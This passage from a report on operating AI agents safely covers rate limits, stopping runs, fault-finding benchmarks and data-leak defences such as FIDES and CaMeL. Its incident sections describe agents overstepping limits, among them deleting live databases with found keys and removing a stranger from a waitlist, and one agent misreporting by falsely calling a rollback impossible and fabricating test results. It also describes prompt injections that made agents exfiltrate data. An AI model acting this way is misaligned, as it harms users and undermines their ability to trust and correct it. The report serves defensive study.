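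If an error gets past these checks, rate limits can keep it small. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets them for each agent, tool and session to contain runaway behaviour. *Governed MCP* (2026) uses them to keep a faulty agent from overwhelming a system by repeating the same call in a loop.

However, a limit has to suit the kind of error. Suppose a refund agent starts reading the wrong column of a price list and pays customers £70 each instead of the £30 they are due. At 30 refunds an hour, the company loses 30 × £40 = £1,200 an hour. A cap of £100 per refund wouldn't stop this, and neither would a limit of 40 refunds an hour. But a limit of £1,500 an hour on the total value of refunds would block the 22nd refund, after the company had lost 21 × £40 = £840.

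An alarm based on the refunds could be quicker. A program might compare each payment with the record of returned goods. A few mismatches are normal because staff sometimes approve goodwill payments, so the program would raise an alarm only after ten in a row. At 30 refunds an hour, ten refunds take 20 minutes.

| How the company stops the error | Refunds overpaid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily review finds it after 24 hours | 720 | £28,800 |
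| Alarm after ten, and a person stops the agent an hour later | 40 | £1,600 |
| Limit of £1,500 an hour | 21 | £840 |
| Alarm after ten stops the agent automatically | 10 | £400 |
| Check blocks any refund above the amount due | 0 | £0 |

With a daily review, the loss can reach £28,800 because the error might begin just after one review and continue until the next. The alarm limits the loss to £400 only if it stops the agent automatically. If it goes off at 11 pm and nobody responds until 8 am, the agent makes another 270 refunds and the total loss reaches £11,200. An automatic stop makes customers with valid claims wait, but a delayed refund is much easier to put right than an overpayment.

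Limits like these are crude, so researchers have looked for subtler early signs that a run is going wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of identifying failed runs from the number of steps and the links between them. It scored each method on how well it ranked failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete trace.

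Results looked better on 376 software-writing runs, where one method scored 0.74 after a quarter of the run. But a model that used only the run's size scored about 0.79, because failed runs were generally shorter. A live monitor couldn't use size this way, because a run's quarter point is unknown until the run ends. For customer service, a limit on the total value of refunds is much safer than a warning based on the shape of a run.

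### Stopping more than the agent

Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but it doesn't cancel actions that are already waiting elsewhere. If the refund agent has placed 15 payments in the payment system's next batch, they will still go out and cost another £600. Scheduled emails may also still go out, and other agents may still be working on tasks the refund agent gave them.

Stopping an agent completely means suspending the run and every run it started, revoking the agent's keys so that no remaining process can use them, and cancelling or holding queued actions. The company needs a separate account to cancel these actions, because the agent's own keys no longer work. If the log links each queued payment or email to a run number, a program can find all the ones from the stopped runs in seconds. Otherwise, somebody has to search each queue by hand before the batch goes out.

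Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave records inconsistent. The agent may have sent a customer's refund but not yet marked the return as paid, so another agent or an employee could pay it again. Whoever restarts the work should first search the trace for steps that began but have no recorded result, and check in the payment system whether those steps went through.

### Finding the faulty step

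Someone then has to find out what went wrong, or the agent may repeat the mistake when it restarts. In a study by Barke and colleagues, human readers spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run, depending on the kind of task. At that pace, 100 failed runs a day would occupy almost five people full time, so researchers have tried using language models to read the runs instead.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced one of the first tests of whether models can find the step where a task went wrong. The test, Who&When, consists of 184 failed tasks in which people marked the decisive mistake. Models found the step more easily when they read a trace piece by piece, because they often lost track of details in a long one. TRAIL, a benchmark from the same year, has 148 traces with human labels.

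Scores on Who&When have risen since then. *DAAF* (2026) compares methods on the part of the set where software assembled the agent teams. Models shown the whole trace at once found the exact step in 22% of cases, and models that read it step by step found it in 30%. Two methods from 2026 reached 42% and 48%. On the hand-built teams, the best of these methods found the step in only 26% of cases. Some of the improvement may come from better models, since the comparison did not use the same model throughout.

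Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on 126 of the same runs, which come from a 2025 benchmark. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step first in 45% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests, while random guessing would score 12%.

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' method, gives the model more evidence. It generates rules from the tools' definitions, any company policy and the earlier steps of the run, then checks each step against them. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt were available. AgentRx counted the shirts in the database's reply and recorded that the numbers didn't match. A language model then reads the broken rules along with the trace and picks the first mistake the run never recovered from.

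| Task | Failed runs | Median steps | Right step, model alone | Right step, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from older benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved on earlier work, a method adapted from Who&When, by an average of 75%, but its gain over the same model working alone was 2 to 13 percentage points. The high score on cloud incidents is less impressive because half of those runs had three steps or fewer. In the cheaper version, the extra checking raised the cost per run from $0.05 to $0.18, still far less than the cost of 20 minutes of an employee's time.

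Errors in longer tasks remain difficult to locate. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested four models from 2026 on seven sets of failed runs and counted an answer as correct if it named the labelled step or one of the three steps before it. The models averaged 41% to 44% overall, but only 13% to 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding software tasks.

These percentages are less exact than they appear, partly because people can disagree about which step was at fault. In one Who&When run, the original labels mark a mistake that the agents recovered from. Barke and colleagues instead blame a later step, where an agent invented a file location. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found runs with several plausible faulty steps, where the model often chose a later one in the same chain of events. The benchmark counts such an answer as wrong, but an investigator could work back from it to the earlier mistake.

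Other scores are too high. In some tests, researchers plant an error in a run and ask a model to find it, but planting the error can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that one group of runs contained no written reasoning after the planted error. Choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time, even though this requires no understanding of the task.

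The method in *VERSE* (2026) located planted errors more often than natural ones. It found the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with planted errors, and came within one step in 57.3%. On 208 failed runs that people had labelled, its first choice matched a labelled step only 22.6% of the time. A near miss would still leave an investigator with three steps to read instead of dozens. When the planted error was a missing edit, the method found the exact step in just 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%.

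### How well people read traces

People also understand an agent's run much better and faster when the trace is easy to follow. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people who had used coding agents what had happened in a run and what had gone wrong. With ordinary logs, they got 76% of the questions right and took about 100 seconds per question. With a diagram of the run, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question. The questions were multiple choice and covered only part of each run, so both scores are probably higher than they would be in a real investigation.

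In *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), 12 participants had the harder task of finding faults in the software that controls an agent. Only 17% of attempts succeeded with conventional tools, compared with 60% when participants could pause the agent, step through its actions and edit its instructions. Their general understanding of what the agent did rose only from 64% to 67%. People can evidently follow most of a trace without finding the cause of a failure.

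Both studies were small and tested people familiar with coding agents. An office manager who rarely sees a trace would probably do worse. A sensible division of labour is for a model to suggest a few steps, citing the entries that support each one, and for a person to check these suggestions against the affected system's own records.

### Undo, compensate or neither

A company can start repairing the damage before it knows the cause. To recover the overpaid refunds, it needs a list of who received what. It can work out later why the agent read the wrong column. Which damage it can repair depends on the kind of action the agent took.

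| Action | Remedy | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a delivery date | Undo it by restoring the old date | The old value and any later changes |
| Deleted a database | Undo it if a separate copy exists | The time and location of the latest copy |
| Overpaid a refund | Compensate by asking for the money or deducting it later | The recipient, the amount paid and the amount due |
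| Sent a confidential email to a stranger | Neither, though the company can warn those affected | The recipient and the exact text |

Undoing an agent's action is harder when someone has since changed the same record. Suppose an agent changes a delivery date from Monday to Tuesday, and an employee later corrects it to Thursday. Restoring Monday would erase the employee's correction. The program that reverses the change should first check that the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and ask a person what to do if it is not.

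Compensating actions usually undo only part of an error. Of 720 overpaid customers, some will have spent the money and others will ignore the letter asking for it back. The company may also decide that recovering £40 is not worth the staff time and lost goodwill. If the system stopped automatically after ten refunds, the company could phone all ten customers in a morning.

Some systems let users go back to an earlier step of a run and continue from there with new instructions. Yan and colleagues built this feature for coding agents, and one participant used it to change an app's design without repeating the planning. However, going back doesn't recall an email or payment that the agent has already sent. The company can leave time to cancel these by adding a delay, such as holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or sending refunds once an hour.

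### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, while he was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, according to screenshots he posted that SFist (2025) describes. Both protections were only instructions, which the system did not enforce.

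The agent then made matters worse by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, it also produced fake data and fabricated test results. Lemkin seems to have believed the rollback claim at first, although The Stack notes that Replit's beginners' guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

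The checkpoints that Replit's platform had saved were therefore the useful record, because they made the loss temporary. The conversation with the agent established what it had done, but probably prolonged the outage by giving Lemkin a reason not to try the repair. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test version could not reach customers' data.

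### The PocketOS database

The nine-second deletion described at the start of this report happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its login details didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the live database. Revoking the keys PocketOS meant the agent to use would not have disabled the one it found.

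A delay would have helped, but a rate limit would not, since one request did all the damage. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since applied the same delay to that route. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the key had far more access than its purpose required. Crane writes that Railway's keys could not be restricted to particular operations, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but the process for creating them did not make that option obvious.

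PocketOS identified the cause quickly because it had a record of the exact request, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation is plausible, but the recorded request is stronger evidence.

Although the cause was known, more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. The deletion had made the backups appear unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, which survived because they were stored in other companies' systems.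 Railway later recovered the database from its own copies, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete. An accurate list of surviving backups would have shortened the disruption much more than a fuller trace of the agent's run.

### The gym waiting list

In the Australian gym case, the agent made a small change that nobody is known to have undone. According to Android Authority's summary of an ABC News report, Andrew, who works at an AI company, was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's places, and removed another customer.

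The record of the request matters here because people disagree about what Andrew asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the removal as something he did not explicitly approve. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had explicitly asked whether the agent could put him first. But asking whether the agent could do it is not the same as ordering it to. A preview showing that moving Andrew up meant removing somebody else would have made the difference clear and given him the chance to refuse.

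The record also included an identifier for the person who had lost their place, but Andrew could not tell from it who they were. The agent could not restore the place, and told him that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the list. The company that runs the booking system could presumably have matched the identifier to a customer and corrected the list. The company told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters, and The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have contacted the customer.

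## Preventing leaks of sensitive data

A company cannot take back leaked data. Reading the log afterwards can help it warn the people affected and replace leaked passwords, but preventing a leak requires checking the data before it leaves the company. The first task is therefore to find every route by which an agent could send data out.

### Where data can leave

In the customer-email case, the obvious exit is the email. The same run has several others.

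| Exit | How customer data could leave | Where a check could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the user | The agent shows an employee a record that the employee may not read | Before the answer appears |
| Tool arguments | The agent puts 41 records into an email or a request to an outside service | At the gateway that handles tool calls |
| Messages between agents | The agent gives a whole customer file to a second agent that needs only an address | In the software that connects the agents |
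| Shared memory | The agent saves details that another employee's run later retrieves | Where the agent saves and retrieves them |
| Web requests | The agent opens an outside page, and the address it requests contains customer details | At the gateway or on the network |
| The AI supplier | The model's input, including all 41 records, goes to the supplier's servers | Before the text reaches the model |

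Companies easily overlook the last exit because they use it at every step. If the model runs on a supplier's machines, the supplier receives the 41 records as soon as the agent reads them, even if a check later blocks the email. This is acceptable if the company has agreed to it and the supplier handles the data properly.

Some AI suppliers apparently fail to keep prompts confidential. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and canary credentials, which are fake login details that raise an alert when somebody uses them. Third parties opened the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos reported signs that suppliers had been broken into and that companies running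 models for online marketplaces had accessed prompts without authorisation.

Coding agents can send secrets to their suppliers even when nobody is attacking them. Roleke placed realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, sent to their suppliers. When one prompt asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up, each agent sent at least one secret in every run. The test was small and published on a personal blog, and the prompt invited the agents to open configuration files, but employees make such requests every day.

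### What a check of the final answer misses

A company that adds only one check will probably put it on the agent's final answer. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much such a check would miss. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task gave the agents access to 29 sensitive items, of which they needed three. Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as two agents, with one giving work to the other, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

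| Where a leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

When agents worked in pairs, their final answers leaked less sensitive data, but the system as a whole leaked more. In 2,076 runs (41.7% of the total), the final answer was clean but an internal message or the shared memory contained data it shouldn't have. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs. The check would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anything (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

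Most of these leaks did not reach an outsider. The benchmark counts as a leak any item that the receiving agent did not need, so a scheduling agent that passes a patient's diagnosis to another agent at the same hospital has leaked it. This standard is strict but reasonable, because internal messages often end up in logs and on suppliers' servers. Leaks to outside tools are harder to excuse. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, the agents sent unneeded sensitive data to such tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

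Messages between agents leaked sensitive data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest kind of attack (66.3%), because the models passed on too much context. The rates vary a lot with the model and the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's internal messages leaked data in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large's in 96.2%, while a separate test of four popular agent frameworks found rates of 28% to 35%. All five models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between internal messages and final answers, which appeared with every model.

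In a set of tasks without attacks, telling the agents to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. In 120 tasks, a filter on the internal channels cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because agents sometimes needed the data that the filter removed. The filter used a list of the protected items and of what each channel could carry. A company would have to write that list itself.

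Government testers have also begun to judge more than an agent's final answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) brought together AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They gave two models tasks in English and eight other languages, including 79 tasks about leaks. Human reviewers and two other models judged each complete run, including the tool calls and the reasoning before them. The network mainly wanted to improve methods for testing agents, so it put less weight on the models' scores.

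Its leak tasks are of three kinds. In some, the user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request is innocent but a file contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest have no attacker. For example, a user asks the agent to publish a file of prepared tweets, one of which contains a password, or to send information to a name that several contacts share. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks which contact the user means. It fails if it refuses an innocent task outright, which is sensible because an agent could avoid every leak by refusing everything, but it would be useless.

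Current models can fail at tasks of this last kind. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the data security company Cyberhaven tested five models on 100 simulated publishing tasks, and that confidential information leaked in 87 of them. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks and chose the tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they happen at work. It is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's discretion when it has permission to publish.

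### Scanning the content

The usual protection at an exit is a content scanner, which checks outgoing text for sensitive material. The simplest kind looks for patterns, such as the fixed length and check digit of card numbers or the recognisable formats of many passwords and keys. A company can add its own patterns, such as the format of its customer numbers. Pattern scanners are fast and cheap, and they rarely block harmless text.

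They have trouble with text that a language model has rewritten. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a model that replaces a diagnosis code with a statement that the patient is being treated for diabetes. Another model writes that an account holds more than $50,000 instead of giving the balance. No pattern matches either sentence, but both disclose the secret. Rewording like this accounted for 82% of the leaks they classified. They compared several scanners on 1,000 pieces of text:

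| Scanner | Leaks found | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker words only | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Marker words and known formats | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The false-alarm rates in the last two rows are doubtful, because adding scanners should not reduce false alarms unless the scanners can overrule each other. About 5% is a reasonable estimate. If each of the example company's 10,000 daily runs sent out one harmless message, a scanner with that rate would hold about 500 of them a day.

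Encoding can also hide sensitive data from a scanner. If the agent compresses a file, converts it to another alphabet or takes a picture of it, the result matches nothing on the scanner's list. A scanner can decode common formats but cannot try every possible one, and a language model may not recognise an unusual one either. It is safer to hold anything the scanner cannot read if it is going to an outside address.

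Some scanners measure how similar the outgoing text is to a protected record. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that this fails when the text is short or has a different structure, because the similarity score is then a poor indicator of whether the text contains the secret. Its proposed system uses a language model to compare the text with the protected records. The model outputs only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could itself disclose part of a record.

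### Following the data instead

A check can also ignore the wording and ask where the information came from. This is called data-flow tracking, or information-flow control in the research literature. It has four steps:

1. When the agent reads something, the system attaches a label that lists who may read it. For an email, this could be the sender and the recipients. For a document, it could be everyone with permission to open it.
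2. When the agent combines several items, the system gives the result a label that lists only the people who may read all of them.
3. Before a tool call sends anything out, the system compares the recipients with the label.
4. If a recipient is not on the list, the system blocks the call or asks a person.

Let R(x) be the set of people who may read item x. Anything made from items a and b has the label R(a) ∩ R(b), the people who may read both. The system allows a message m only if all its recipients belong to R(m).

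In the customer-email case, the agent read 41 rows at step 3, one for each customer. Staff may read every row, but each customer may read only their own.

| Data in the draft | Who may read it | Email to customer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 only | Staff and customer 1 | Allow |
| Rows 1 and 2 | Staff | Hold |
| All 41 rows | Staff | Hold |

The agent's draft came from all 41 rows, so its label lists only staff. Customer 1 isn't on the list, so the system holds the email. It would hold it even if the agent had reworded the other customers' details, encoded them or put them in a picture, because the check compares lists of people and doesn't use the text. The label can also stay with the data in later runs, if any folder where the agent saves the data stores the label too. It can then stop leaks split between runs, which sequence rules can miss (see "Detecting misuse and unauthorised actions").

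How well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. If somebody has given the whole company permission to open a salary spreadsheet, the system will let the agent send it to the whole company. It makes sense to clean up old permissions before using them to control what an agent can send.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. It gives data a second label, trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is any decision the model makes after reading it. A rule can then forbid the agent to send money or messages on the basis of untrusted text. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so a hidden instruction cannot override it.

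But one untrusted email would then block the rest of the run. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. The planning model sees only a name for the email. It can use that name to have the system send the email to the manager without reading it. If the task requires reading the email, FIDES gives it to a second model that has no tools and so cannot act on any instruction it finds. That model can write a summary, which is also hidden from the planning model behind a name. It can also answer a question with only "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for a hidden instruction or a stolen secret.

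Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections. In the tests with GPT-4o, 152 of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. None succeeded against the ordinary agent either once it had the same rules, so the rules provided the protection. The envelopes were meant to let FIDES complete tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked.

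| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES therefore recovered only part of the loss, and few companies would accept an agent that fails half its tasks. Some failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the envelopes. With FIDES, the stronger model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

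This test used only prompt injection attacks, so it did not measure how often FIDES would stop an agent that copied the wrong rows by mistake, although the same comparison of lists should catch that too. FIDES also doesn't stop outsiders from inferring sensitive data from the agent's actions. If the agent sends a reminder only to customers who are behind on their payments, anyone who sees that a customer received one learns something about that customer's finances, even if the reminder doesn't mention them.

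### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, without tools, reads the emails and documents. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules before every tool call. For example, a rule could forbid sending an email based on private data to anyone without permission to read that data. Hidden text in an email can change the contents of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

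*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark in which one agent gives work to four specialists. There, however, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

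Data can leak when agents pass information to one another, even if each agent is protected. In one test, a user asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. CaMeL protected all three agents, and the first two ignored the instruction. But the summary they passed on still contained it, and the third agent treated everything it received from another agent as an instruction from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the outsider.

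Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents send instructions and data separately, with the origin of the data attached. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately and none with the new arrangement. Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks under the new arrangement. Older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

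These experiments left out the rules about who may receive which data, so they show how well CaMeL keeps an outsider from taking control of an agent, which would prevent some leaks, but not how well it stops an agent from sending an email to the wrong person. Turning on such rules seems to greatly reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival design, ELBA, on AgentDojo's chat tasks. ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL without the rules and roughly twice as many with them. Both designs resisted all 105 attacks even without the rules. ELBA lets the model that reads untrusted text use some tools, and relies on the labels to restrict what it can do next.

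### When everything becomes restricted

Suppose the agent in the customer-email case reads all 41 rows but writes a correct email that mentions only customer 1. The email is harmless, but the system holds it anyway. The system tracks that the model read 41 rows but cannot reliably determine which of them influenced the text, so it has to treat the email as if all of them did.

The problem grows during a run because each new item the agent reads can only shorten the list of permitted readers, and the shorter list applies to everything the agent writes afterwards. After opening one confidential file and a few private emails, an assistant may be unable to send anything to anyone. Researchers call this label creep. Employees would think the assistant was broken and would soon look for one without labels.

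The easiest remedy is for the agent to read less data. If it had asked the database for only one customer's row, the email would have gone out without a hold. A company can also have a separate agent read the sensitive data and pass on only what the other agents need. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that restricting sensitive tool calls to particular agents let more tasks finish, but that no arrangement of agents removed the problem completely.

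Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model really used and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with a small open model. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of runs. None of the 34 attack calls got through. At the example company, with 10,000 runs a day, the same rate would leave 390 runs a day with a label missing. Most of them would send nothing harmful, but a company with medical records might prefer to keep every label and accept the extra holds.

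A fixed rule can sometimes release restricted information that is still held, for example by allowing an order number and a delivery date but no free text. Otherwise an employee has to approve the message, and should see which label caused the hold. A warning such as "This email draws on the records of 40 other customers" is much more useful than "sensitive content detected". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as open problems how finely to label the text that a model reads and how to release information without blocking too many tasks. For now, full tracking suits agents with a narrow job and very sensitive data. A general office assistant can start with labels on a few kinds of data, such as health records, salaries and passwords.

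### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could follow those instructions and send internal data out through a web request. The employee did not have to click on anything.

Two controls should have prevented this, but Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions did not recognise the email as an attack, and its restrictions on outside web addresses did not stop the request. The researchers found the flaw before any known attack, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Checking labels would have been easier than filtering, because it only required establishing that internal data was about to go to an outsider, not that the email was an attack.

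### The confidential emails

In early 2026, Copilot's chat feature summarised emails marked as confidential, even though customers had set rules to exclude such emails. The fault affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already entitled to see.

The emails were labelled correctly, but the software that should have acted on the labels failed. A company that checked only whether its staff were labelling their emails would have found nothing wrong. This fault was separate from the gap in Copilot's audit log. A company could have caught the labelling fault by putting a test email labelled confidential in each folder and regularly asking Copilot to summarise it.

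### The passwords

In the November 2026 case mentioned at the start of this report, a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. Udinmwen reports that the assistant instead collected the computer's stored settings, which included live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed passwords for working systems and access tokens for personnel data. Earlier warnings didn't stop it because it kept no memory of them between sessions.

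The account of the leak comes from the assistant's own admission. The warnings evidently didn't stop the assistant, since it repeated the mistake. A fixed block on reading these files would have worked in every session, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant remembers. Without a block, a scanner between the computer and the supplier could have removed the passwords, which are among the few secrets that a pattern scanner finds easily. The company also has to replace every password the assistant read, and to identify them it needs a list of the files the assistant read in all ten sessions.

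### The screenshots

Pattern scanners could not have caught another recent leak. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots to proposed changes on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agents' tool could send only text, so the agents created public storage areas, uploaded the pictures and linked to them. Some of the pictures showed customers' billing records and an internal payments console.

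The companies' scanners read text but not images. Checks of the companies' own GitHub accounts also missed the images, because 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal account. The developers saw the screenshots they had asked for and had no reason to investigate. Glow, which sells security software, found the images from outside. Checking the agent's action would have been enough here. An agent working on private code rarely needs to create something public, so a company can hold every request to do so for a person to review, without having to analyze the image.

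### The saved approvals

Approval prompts are a security feature, but they can also lead to leaks. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the agent saves the approved command in a file, along with any password it contains. Some developers later published this file with the rest of their project. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords and keys in 1,994 public projects. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), some of these were in older versions of the projects and in stored transcripts of the agents' conversations, so deleting the file from the current version is not enough.

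The approval prompt worked as intended each time, because the developer had agreed to run the command. But nobody decided whether the command's text could be stored or published. Scanning for passwords before publication would have caught many of them, but removing them before saving the command would have been better. The same applies to the logs that a company keeps on purpose (see "Protecting privacy in the records").

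## Protecting privacy in the records

The saved-approvals file leaked passwords because it stored the full text of every command the developers had approved. A full trace stores much more. In the customer-email case, it would include 41 customers' records, both drafts and the employee's instruction word for word, along with any password or access token that a tool returned. The trace copies data that the company already protects elsewhere, but those protections do not apply to the copy. For example, every engineer may be able to search the log, even if only a few people can open a record in the customer database.

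An agent's trace also records in detail how an employee works. It includes questions people would not ask a manager, such as how to do a basic part of their job or how much sick leave they have left, as well as drafts they abandoned and mistakes they corrected before anyone noticed. An employee who gives an agent ten tasks a day leaves about 2,200 time-stamped instructions in a working year.

### When the logs leak

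In March 2026, the security start-up Codewall disclosed that it had broken into Lilli, an internal AI tool at the consulting firm McKinsey. The Stack reports that, by Codewall's count, more than 46 million chat logs and 728,000 private files were exposed. Codewall could also read individual employees' search histories, which showed what each was working on. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the chats were in plain text and covered strategy, mergers and work for clients.

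In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey wrote that it had fixed the flaw within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, since Codewall counted what an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey described what it believes anyone did reach. Codewall has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. But its founder also said that McKinsey's own tests had missed the flaw for more than two years, and the reliability of a "no evidence" finding over such a period depends on the records of who opened the database.

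Logs that engineers keep to fix faults can be just as revealing. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found more than a million log entries from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. They included users' chats and secret keys that let software use DeepSeek's services. Business Today's *Moltbook left its production database open, exposing millions of AI agent records* (2026) describes a similar exposure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the about 4,000 private conversations there contained login details for other companies' services, so the leak could have led to others.

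Deleting logs quickly reduces the damage from a leak but does not eliminate it. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports on an unprotected store with 116 GB of logs from three popular apps. It held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but anyone who came back every few days could have collected the new ones. The logs also contained access tokens, which may let a stranger act as the user.

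### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

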